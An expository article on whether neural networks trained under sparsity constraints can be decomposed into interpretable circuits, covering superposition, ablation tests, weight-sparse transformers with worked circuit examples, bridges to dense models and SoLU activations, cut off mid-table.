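# Decomposability of neural networks trained under simplicity constraints

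## What it means to decompose a network, and what can be constrained

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm it runs. Training produces that algorithm by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of explaining the algorithm into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A network is decomposable if it splits into parts whose roles can be stated separately and together account for what the network does.

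Ordinary networks do not obviously split this way. Some researchers have responded by changing how they train the network rather than how they analyse it. They impose a simplicity constraint, which is a rule or penalty in training that limits how complicated the network's internal computation can be. For example, it might allow only a few non-zero weights, or only a few active neurons at a time. They hope the resulting network will be divisible into mechanisms that a person can write down. Most of the evidence so far comes from small language models trained in 2025 and 2026.

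### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the dominant architecture for language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream: a running vector, one for each token, that every layer reads from and adds to. The entries of the vector are residual channels. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each layer makes two additions to the stream $h$:

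$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The stream at the end of the network is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers wrote. This helps anyone trying to take the network apart, since they can examine each term of the sum by itself.

Attention moves information from one token position to another. An attention block contains several heads, and each head computes three short vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. For example, a model that writes Python code has to close a string with the same quotation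 mark that opened it, perhaps twenty tokens earlier. One head can carry that information forward if the query at the last position matches the key at the opening mark and the value there encodes which mark it was.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of the vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. The neuron's row of $W_1$ determines which residual channels it reads from, and its column of $W_2$ determines which channels it writes to. In a dense model, meaning an ordinary network in which almost all weights are non-zero, every neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel.

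Normalisation layers rescale the stream to a standard size before other parts read it. Barez and colleagues leave them out of their equations because, for a fixed input, the operation is close to a linear map with one overall scaling factor, and neighbouring weights can absorb the linear part. But the scaling factor changes with the input because it depends on all the channels. A large value in one channel therefore shrinks what later parts read from all the others.

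### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the parts, and in image models they sometimes work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. It also reports that neurons with a single meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Under the fairly strict definition used by Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour on both. Attention heads are no better, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and some representations may span several layers.

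Part of the problem is the choice of axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". If two neurons each represent one feature, rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost. Rotating back restores one feature per neuron.

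Leaving normalisation aside, one can rotate the residual stream of a dense model, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a network with exactly the same outputs but entirely different channels. It is therefore not very useful to ask what channel 300 of a dense model stands for. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

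The other explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If there are more features than neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand, using a geometry that Elhage and colleagues found in tiny trained networks. There are three features and only two dimensions to hold them. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows stand 120 degrees apart:

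$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. We store a set of active features by adding their arrows, and read a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU.

| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
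| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact, because the other two features each pick up interference of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active, each is read out as 0.5 instead of 1. If feature 1 is one of the two, a later neuron that reads only along $w_1$ gets the same input as when feature 1 is active alone at half strength.

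The two-feature error comes from the readout, not the storage. Someone who knew that at most two features were active could recover both exactly, since the vector (0.5, 0.87) lies between $w_1$ and $w_2$ and there is only one way to build it from that pair. With all three active, the information is lost because the arrows cancel, leaving the same stored vector as when no features are active.

The scheme works well if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, which is roughly 1% of the inputs where any feature is active. If each is instead active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs.

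The two stored numbers can be treated as neurons. The first is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3. The second is zero for feature 1 and has opposite signs for features 2 and 3. Neither number represents a single feature, and unlike in the 45-degree case, no choice of axes would change that.

Elhage and colleagues call activations decomposable if they split into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They argue that without something like this property, one would have to hold the entire model in one's head to reason about it. Features in superposition can still have the property, since the direction $w_1$ represents feature 1 whatever else is active. But they are harder to access, because reading them requires knowing their directions, which are not known in advance in a trained network.

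Researchers have not settled how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis and cite a result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whether packing features together lowers a network's error is a separate question.

### Three meanings of "decomposable"

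Researchers who say that a network has become more interpretable may have quite different achievements in mind.

Part-level decomposability means that each part of a network has one role that can be stated. For example, a neuron might be active only after an opening quotation mark. Such a neuron is called monosemantic. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same idea to single weights and reports that, in networks with few connections, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can each be explained individually.

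Circuit-level decomposability means that a small circuit carries out a given behaviour. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that researchers credit with the behaviour. Definitions of a node vary widely, and some work uses whole attention heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the finest grain available. Each node is an individual neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, and each edge is one non-zero weight.

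Whole-network decomposability means that the roles of the parts together account for everything the network does on all its data. Strictly speaking, only a network with this property is "decomposable" without qualification.

Evidence that single parts of a network can be understood is not evidence that its circuits can be, and evidence about circuits does not settle whether the whole network can be understood. Even if every neuron had exactly one role, a simple behaviour might still need ten thousand neurons, and a list of ten thousand legible items would not explain much. Something close to this has happened. Gao and colleagues note that earlier researchers built circuits from features that a separate tool had extracted from a dense model, and that these circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

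A small circuit can also have parts that are hard to interpret. In the sparse networks of Gao and colleagues, the circuits for harder tasks are compact, but they contain concepts spread over several nodes, and those nodes also have other roles.

The longest step is from circuits to the whole network. Researchers find each circuit on one kind of input, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Gao and colleagues measured circuits on 20 hand-made tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python code, but their networks had learned to predict every token in a large body of code. Even perfect circuits for all 20 tasks would leave most of what the networks learned unexplained, and would not show what else the same nodes do. Gao and colleagues concede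 that compact circuits for particular tasks do not fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

A neuron's role can also look clearer than it is. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators interpreted directions inside BERT, an older language model, by reading the text that activated each direction most strongly. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the text came from. So a claim that a neuron has one role should specify the data on which it has that role.

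Some philosophers object to the idea of a correct decomposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without holding that one of these is the true level. They suggest judging decompositions of networks by how well they support prediction and intervention. This seems right, since whole-network decomposability does not require a unique set of parts, and two different decompositions could both be acceptable. But each would still have to account for what the network does, which is the difficult part.

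### Removing parts to test an explanation

Researchers usually test whether a part matters by removing (ablating) it and seeing what changes. Since they cannot delete a number from a calculation, they instead fix the part's value at zero (zero ablation) or at its average over a dataset (mean ablation).

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which neurons look relevant. Take a neuron whose activation is 3 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but later layers may depend on that constant 3. Zero ablation removes it and may damage the output, whereas mean ablation replaces 3 with 3, so the neuron looks irrelevant. If a circuit still works after everything else is mean-ablated, what works is therefore the circuit plus many frozen averages, which act as extra constants in the calculation.

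Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes in normal operation. For example, if a neuron is at 10 on one input in ten and at 0 otherwise, its mean is 1. Sharkey and colleagues list this kind of problem among the drawbacks of perturbation methods, which can push a model into states outside its training distribution, where it may behave oddly.

To find a circuit by pruning, researchers ablate parts of a trained network until they have the smallest set of parts that still performs a task. Gao and colleagues attach an on/off mask to every node and train the masks, with the network's weights fixed, to keep both the task error and the number of surviving nodes low. They hold each switched-off node at its mean activation over the training data. They then test whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning the network still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and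 whether it is necessary, meaning the network fails when only the circuit is ablated.

A circuit can pass both tests and still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the intact network performs, and a network with nearly everything removed is not intact. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that a substitute for part of a network preserves the network's behaviour from the claim that an account of the mechanism predicts how changes not used to build the account will affect the network's internals and output. A substitute can preserve behaviour without following the original computation. Gao and colleagues likewise call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies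 that the swap should make no difference.

### What training can constrain

There are two broad ways to get a network that people can decompose. One is to train an ordinary network for performance alone and analyse it afterwards. Sparse autoencoders do this for activations by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits the trained weights instead. The other way, which Sharkey and colleagues call intrinsic interpretability, is to train the network so that it is easier to decompose from the start.

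Part of the case for training a network to be decomposable is that it could save compute. Analyzing a model with sparse dictionaries requires training a second network for every layer studied, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. A model that was decomposable from the start would avoid this extra training, which would save compute overall provided that the constraint did not make the model itself take much more compute to train.

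A simplicity constraint can apply to several things:

- Training can force most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has few connections (weight sparsity).
- The network can keep only the few largest neuron activations on each input and set the rest to zero (activation sparsity).
- A rule can limit how many attention heads may link the same pair of token positions, or how many positions one head may draw on.
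- Training can assign every neuron a location in space and penalise long connections more than short ones, so that neurons which work together end up close to each other.
- The designer can divide the network into modules and restrict the links between them, or let only a few modules run on any given input.

Limiting a network's connections is a separate choice from limiting its active neurons, because a network can have few connections and still have most of its neurons active, or the reverse. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which run only some of their blocks for each token. Gao and colleagues count such models as dense because almost every weight inside the blocks is non-zero.

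Rotating a dense model's residual stream leaves its output unchanged, but the same rotation would turn most of the zeros in a sparse weight matrix into non-zero numbers. A limit on non-zero weights therefore ties the network to particular axes of the stream, which makes it reasonable to ask what a single channel represents.

The natural measure for the first two constraints is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a set of weights or activations. L0 is inconvenient to train on because networks learn by following slopes, and a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues explain for sparse autoencoders. A tiny change to a weight of 0.2, for example, leaves it non-zero, so the count doesn't change. Researchers therefore either penalise a smoother quantity, such as the sum of absolute values, or keep only the largest entries and set the rest to zero. The smoother penalty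 also shrinks the entries that remain non-zero.

None of these constraints specifies what the parts of a network should mean. Barez and colleagues contrast them with concept bottleneck models, in which designers pick the concepts in advance and force the computation to pass through them. Simplicity constraints leave the network free to find its own concepts, which is an advantage if one does not know what to look for. But because training optimises a count, the network becomes legible only if optimising that count makes it so.

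According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to make activations interpretable by design had, by early 2025, reduced performance too much and still left some superposition. They also describe how pressure for sparsity can change what the entries in a sparse dictionary stand for. Suppose that one entry stands for "begins with e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", but one active entry is sparser than two, so the dictionary can instead learn an entry that stands for "begins with e, except elephant".

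## The case for sparse weights

The "begins with e, except elephant" entry arises because training rewards having few active entries. A limit on weights discourages such exceptions, because a neuron that excludes "elephant" needs more connections than one that simply detects "begins with e". Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, trained language models under such a limit. They released their results in November 2025 and published them in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

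### Why few connections should help

In a dense model, spreading a concept over many residual channels takes no extra weights, because every neuron already has a weight for every channel. In a sparse model, only a fixed number of weights can be nonzero, so each connection leaves fewer for the rest of the network. Suppose one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and five later neurons use that information. If the first neuron writes to a single channel, this takes six nonzero weights: one to write and five to read. If it writes to ten channels and every reader uses all ten, it takes sixty. This limit therefore favors keeping the concept in one channel. Gao and colleagues expect it also to stop the network from using more neurons for a concept than necessary.

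Superposition is another reason to train with sparse weights. On one hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network whose parts are not tangled together. If so, one could train the larger network directly instead of recovering it from the dense one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes this as the central bet, with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections for each.

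A network can gain neurons without gaining connections. Gao and colleagues make their models larger this way, adding neurons and channels while keeping L0, the number of non-zero weights, the same. If they double both the neurons and the channels, each weight matrix has four times as many entries, but each neuron has half as many connections.

Researchers who train weight-sparse models also object to starting from a dense model. They argue that circuits built from the directions a sparse autoencoder learns hide complex computations that nobody fully understands, so the circuits may partly reflect an analyst's choice of directions. In a weight-sparse model, the circuit consists of the network's own neurons, channels and weights.

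Gao and colleagues put the case most strongly in a summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They describe their circuits as global, meaning one circuit covers every example of a task, whereas some other methods need a separate circuit for each prompt. Many of the circuits are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

### How the training works

The networks closely resemble GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. The training data is Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. Ten billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, and the other 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python.

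Each training step starts with a standard update, in which an optimiser called AdamW adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error in predicting the next token. The procedure then keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep three of its six entries and the update leaves it with 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, the first three are kept and the others become zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The rule also applies to the token embeddings and the biases, which are the constants that a layer adds to its results.

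Weights set to zero can become nonzero again, because Gao and colleagues leave the optimiser unchanged and it still computes updates for them. But the procedure resets these weights to zero after every step, so a single update has to make a weight exceed the smallest one that was kept. In the example, the weight would have to jump from 0 to about 0.4.

The network starts dense, and L0 falls linearly to its target over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues got better results by spreading the decline over the first 80%. They also multiply the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. If L0 falls to a hundredth of its starting value, this factor grows tenfold. Without this adjustment, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit.

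In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. This risks creating dead neurons, which no longer contribute anything, so the procedure leaves each neuron and attention channel at least four non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use this rule again, because it makes the model's predictions worse and may keep neurons that serve no purpose.

The models also have a mild limit on activations. At each point where a block reads, computes or writes a vector, all but the largest quarter of entries by absolute value become zero. The limit does not apply to the residual stream itself, but its values become more concentrated in a few large entries as the weights become sparser, which suggests that weight sparsity produces some activation sparsity on its own.

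Gao and colleagues support the constraint partly by using RMSNorm, which only rescales the channels, so a channel at zero stays at zero. Some transformers use a form of normalisation that also subtracts the average of all channels from each one, which would usually move a channel at zero away from zero.

The other change is a dense bigram table, with one row for each possible current token and one column for each possible next token. The model looks up the row for the most recent token and adds its entries to the final scores for the next token. The table can record which tokens very often follow others in Python without using any of the sparse weights, which leaves the attention and MLP layers free for patterns that depend on more than the last token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than all the non-zero weights in the sparsest models. These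 networks are therefore not sparse throughout, but the table is easy to interpret because each entry only records how likely one token is to follow another.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a penalty that approximates L0 with a smooth function, instead of keeping the largest weights. On a small language-modelling task, the penalty gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

### How the circuits are found

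Gao and colleagues look for small circuits using 20 simple tasks with clear answers, which make failures easy to recognise. In one, the model must decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or writing. In another, it must continue a loop with `in` or a colon, depending on whether the loop began with `for` or `while`.

They then prune the model separately for each task. The on/off mask on node $i$ has a parameter $\tau_i$ and acts on the node's activation $x_i$, whose average is $\bar{x}_i$, as follows:

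$$x_i \;\to\; H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar{x}_i$$

$H$ is a step function that equals 1 when $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The search adjusts the parameters to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes still switched on and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each node counts. Like a count, a step function gives the search no slope to follow, so Gao and colleagues use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when they compute the updates, while the network itself still runs with masks that are fully on or off.

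The circuits are global because the same masks apply to every prompt and every token position. A node that matters for only one prompt in the task must be either included in the circuit or excluded from it for every prompt.

The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, whereas guessing at random between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. For each model and task, Gao and colleagues tune the search over 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, and they report that the early rounds generally give poor results. The size of the final circuit is an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one.

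They chose mean ablation over activation patching, a common method that copies activations from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. In the task about variable types, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them cannot reveal the part of the circuit that carries the name. In early experiments, activation patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. Mean ablation also has problems that bear on whether the circuits describe what the intact network does.

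### Smaller circuits at equal loss

Gao and colleagues' main result is that the circuits in a weight-sparse model are about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary training data. They measure a circuit's size by its number of edges and average it over the 20 tasks. The ratio is similar whether they require a rough circuit or a very accurate one.

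Part of the gap follows from the constraint. Every neuron in a dense model has a non-zero weight for every channel, so if pruning leaves ten neurons and ten channels that they read from, these alone contribute 100 edges. Ten neurons and ten channels in a sparse model might have only fifteen edges between them. I think the comparison is fair, since anyone who wants to explain a circuit has to account for all its edges. But a 16-fold reduction in edges need not mean a 16-fold reduction in neurons. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to reach a given loss, which is far higher for sparse models.

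The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the task collapsed when only their nodes were ablated. The rest of the network therefore does not contain a spare copy of the mechanism that can take over. A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results, although its author doubts that the circuits match the network's true computations.

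There is a trade-off between how well a model predicts code and how small its circuits are. Gao and colleagues varied several settings to see how each affects it:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of non-zero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training data | Better | Generally larger |

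The second row is the most encouraging for the approach, because a larger model with the same $L_0$ can express more and is also easier to trace. It can express more because it has more possible places to put its non-zero weights. Specifying which of $N$ weights are non-zero takes roughly $L_0 \log N$ bits, which grows with $N$ even though the number of connections is fixed. It is easier to trace because each neuron has fewer connections.

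The third row is less encouraging because more training data made the circuits here harder to read, and frontier models owe much of their ability to large amounts of training data. Gao and colleagues also report difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models in their main comparison have 0.9 million to 14.8 million.

Even in these models, the average circuit has several hundred to a few thousand edges, too many to draw on a whiteboard. The circuits that Gao and colleagues explain in detail are much smaller and come from three tasks chosen because their circuits looked simple. The researchers spent about a day on each one, which included removing leftover nodes by hand and changing activations to test their descriptions of the remaining nodes.

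### Closing a string

The simplest of the three circuits closes a string in Python. The string begins with the single token `("` or `('`, and the model has to end it with the matching `")` or `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues draw all of them.

The embedding of the opening token puts a signal in one of two residual channels, depending on the type of quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels, and both neurons write to two further channels:

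- The "quote detector" is positive for both types of opening mark.
- The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

The circuit needs the detector channel to find the opening mark and the classifier channel to identify its type. An attention head ten layers later uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends most to the earlier position with the highest detector value. If the score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the 20 tokens after it, softmax gives the opening mark a weight of $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or about 95%. The head copies the classifier's value from the opening mark to the last position, where a positive number leads to `")` and a negative number to `')`.

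The two neurons account for six of the nine edges, with one incoming edge each and four outgoing edges between them. The other three belong to the attention head, one each for its key, its value and its output. The number of nodes may seem high because writing to a channel and reading from it count as separate nodes.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value across all the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. So treating the query as constant is a good approximation, but not exact.

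Gao and colleagues also looked at what the nodes do on ordinary code, outside the task. The channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. The channel clearly has one role, though they say they picked it as a good example and that other nodes in the circuit are less clean.

Forty-one edges, including the nine in the circuit, connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. That would improve significantly on pruning, which can only find circuits for behaviours that researchers already know to test.

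But this is about as simple as a behaviour can be. In a comment on the Alignment Forum summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions, which would presumably involve many more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Counting brackets

The next task requires a kind of counting, because the model has to close an unfinished Python list with `]` if the list is flat or `]]` if it is nested inside another list. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" about how the circuit for this task works, compared with "confident" about the string circuit.

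The circuit starts with the embedding of the token `[`, which writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these together in one of its value channels, so that the value is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it pays equal attention to every token so far. Its output is therefore an average:

$$\text{depth signal} \approx v \cdot \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

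where $v$ is the value at an opening bracket. The head writes this signal to a residual channel, where a larger number stands for deeper nesting.

The model still has to turn the signal into a choice between two tokens. A second attention head, in layer 4, does this by using the depth signal as its query. This model has attention sinks, meaning that each head has a learned constant $b$ in the denominator of its softmax. If the scores at the earlier positions are $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the total attention that the head pays to them is

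$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is close to zero when the scores are well below $b$, so the head writes almost nothing, and close to one when they are well above $b$. The head therefore produces a strong output only if the depth signal is large enough, and that output makes the model predict `]]`.

Because an average is a poor way to count, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make two mistakes. The first comes from an unmatched `[` in a comment above a flat list, which raises the average and should make the list look nested. When they tested this, the model incorrectly predicted `]]`.

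The second mistake involves long lists. A nested list with two opening brackets among 24 tokens has the same average as a flat list with one among 12, so the model should treat nested lists as flat once they get long enough. Gao and colleagues tested lists with up to about 70 elements and found that as the list grew, the depth signal shrank and the model became more likely to choose `]` by mistake.

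These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the pruning results are. Pruning shows that a circuit can do the task when everything else is frozen. The long-list test used the whole network, and the explanation correctly predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also found the long-list error in dense models of similar capability, so the error is not specific to sparse training. Dense models may well count brackets the same way sparse ones do, but any mechanism whose signal weakens as the list gets longer would make the same mistake.

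The bracket circuit is less tidy than the string circuit. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers had to rescale two activations and leave out parts of the network that they judged redundant. The six channels in their explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model, which has about 0.4 billion parameters, so others can examine the circuit.

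### Tracking the type of a variable

The same model can also track what type of data a variable holds. If a program contains the line `current = set()` and mentions `current` again several lines later, the model should continue with `.add`, because the variable is a set. If the earlier line was `current = ""`, the variable is a string and the model should continue with `+=`.

This takes two steps, because the name and the type are in different tokens. Gao and colleagues believe that a head in layer 4 first copies the name `current` into the position of the `set()` or `""` token, which then holds both the variable's name and its type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, finds the earlier position with a matching key, and copies the type from there.

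The explanation is only a sketch. The computation uses seven attention channels across the two heads, and Gao and colleagues call it partially interpretable because they could not completely split it into parts with one role each. Still, the two steps make sense and resemble how a programmer might look up a variable's type in a table.

### Bridges to dense models

All three circuits come from models that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, because such models are so expensive. One alternative is to build a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and hope that their circuits also occur in larger dense models. Another is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model.

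Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike. Gao and colleagues compared the models' losses on individual tokens and found a correlation of 0.93. Two dense models trained from different random starting points had a correlation of 0.94. So the sparse model has high loss on nearly the same tokens as a dense model. But networks that behave alike could still compute their answers differently.

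To link the computations more directly, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with a set of bridges. A bridge is a pair of maps between the activations of the two models at the same depth. There is one before each attention block and one before each MLP. The encoder $f_i$ turns the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into sparse ones, and the decoder $g_i$ turns the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$ back into dense ones. The first part of the training objective rewards accurate translation in both directions:

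$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\bigr) + \mathrm{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\bigr)$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the size of the target, so that layers with large activations do not dominate.

Even a small translation error could affect exactly the information that later layers need, so the objective also includes runs that use both models. In some, the dense model does the first part of the computation, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model does the rest. In others, the sparse model goes first. Training pushes the final predictions in both cases towards those of the original dense model. Training on every possible mixture of sparse and dense blocks would be ideal, but a four-layer model has eight blocks and thus 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those that switch once.

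They then tested whether a change to one understandable channel in the sparse model would have the expected effect on the dense model. They measured how the channel's activation differs between two prompts, and used the bridge to turn this difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

$$\Delta h^d = \alpha\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{original}})\,r$$

Here $x$ is the activation of the chosen channel, $r$ is that channel's row of the bridge (after some rescaling), and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full difference.

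In the first test, which used the string task, Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed the model's activations as if the string had begun with a single one. The probability that the model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

The second test used a task in which the model should write a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. In the sparse model, one channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model `return True` and pushed this channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than that of a single quotation mark in the first test. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation of the line.

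The training objective already requires the dense model to work with a full set of translated activations. These tests are more demanding because they change only one channel. The string result is good evidence that the dense model uses something corresponding to this channel to choose the closing mark. It does not establish that the dense model computes that information with the same circuit. The weaker result for colons suggests that the dense model may also store relevant information that the chosen channel does not capture.

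Two tests on a four-layer model are limited evidence that the method can explain much larger models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. Such a model would not explain everything a frontier model does, but it could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

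## The case for letting few neurons fire

A network with few connections can still have thousands of neurons active at once, and an explanation of any one prediction would then have to cover all of them. Limiting the number of active neurons makes each prediction simpler to explain, because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream.

The limit also means that spreading each feature over several neurons reduces the number of features a layer can represent at once. If a layer can keep only eight neurons active on each token, it can represent eight features at a time when each takes up one neuron, but only two when each takes up four neurons of its own. Training should therefore favour one neuron per feature, as long as there are enough neurons for all the features, so researchers who limit active neurons often make the layers much wider.

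### A soft limit with a loophole

An early attempt came from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the non-linear function in the MLP, shortly before much the same group published *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each entry of a vector by that entry's softmax weight:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

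For the vector (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax weights are about 0.476 for each 4 and 0.024 for each 1. Multiplying each entry by its weight gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which raises the ratio of the large entries to the small ones from 4 to about 80.

SoLU also shrinks signals that are spread over many neurons. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is about a third as long as the first output.

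SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation straight after SoLU. With this change, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary ones.

They then tested whether people could interpret the neurons. For each neuron, an evaluator who did not know which model it came from spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that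 neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise.

The normalisation step creates a loophole. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the overall size of the vector makes no difference to the result:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
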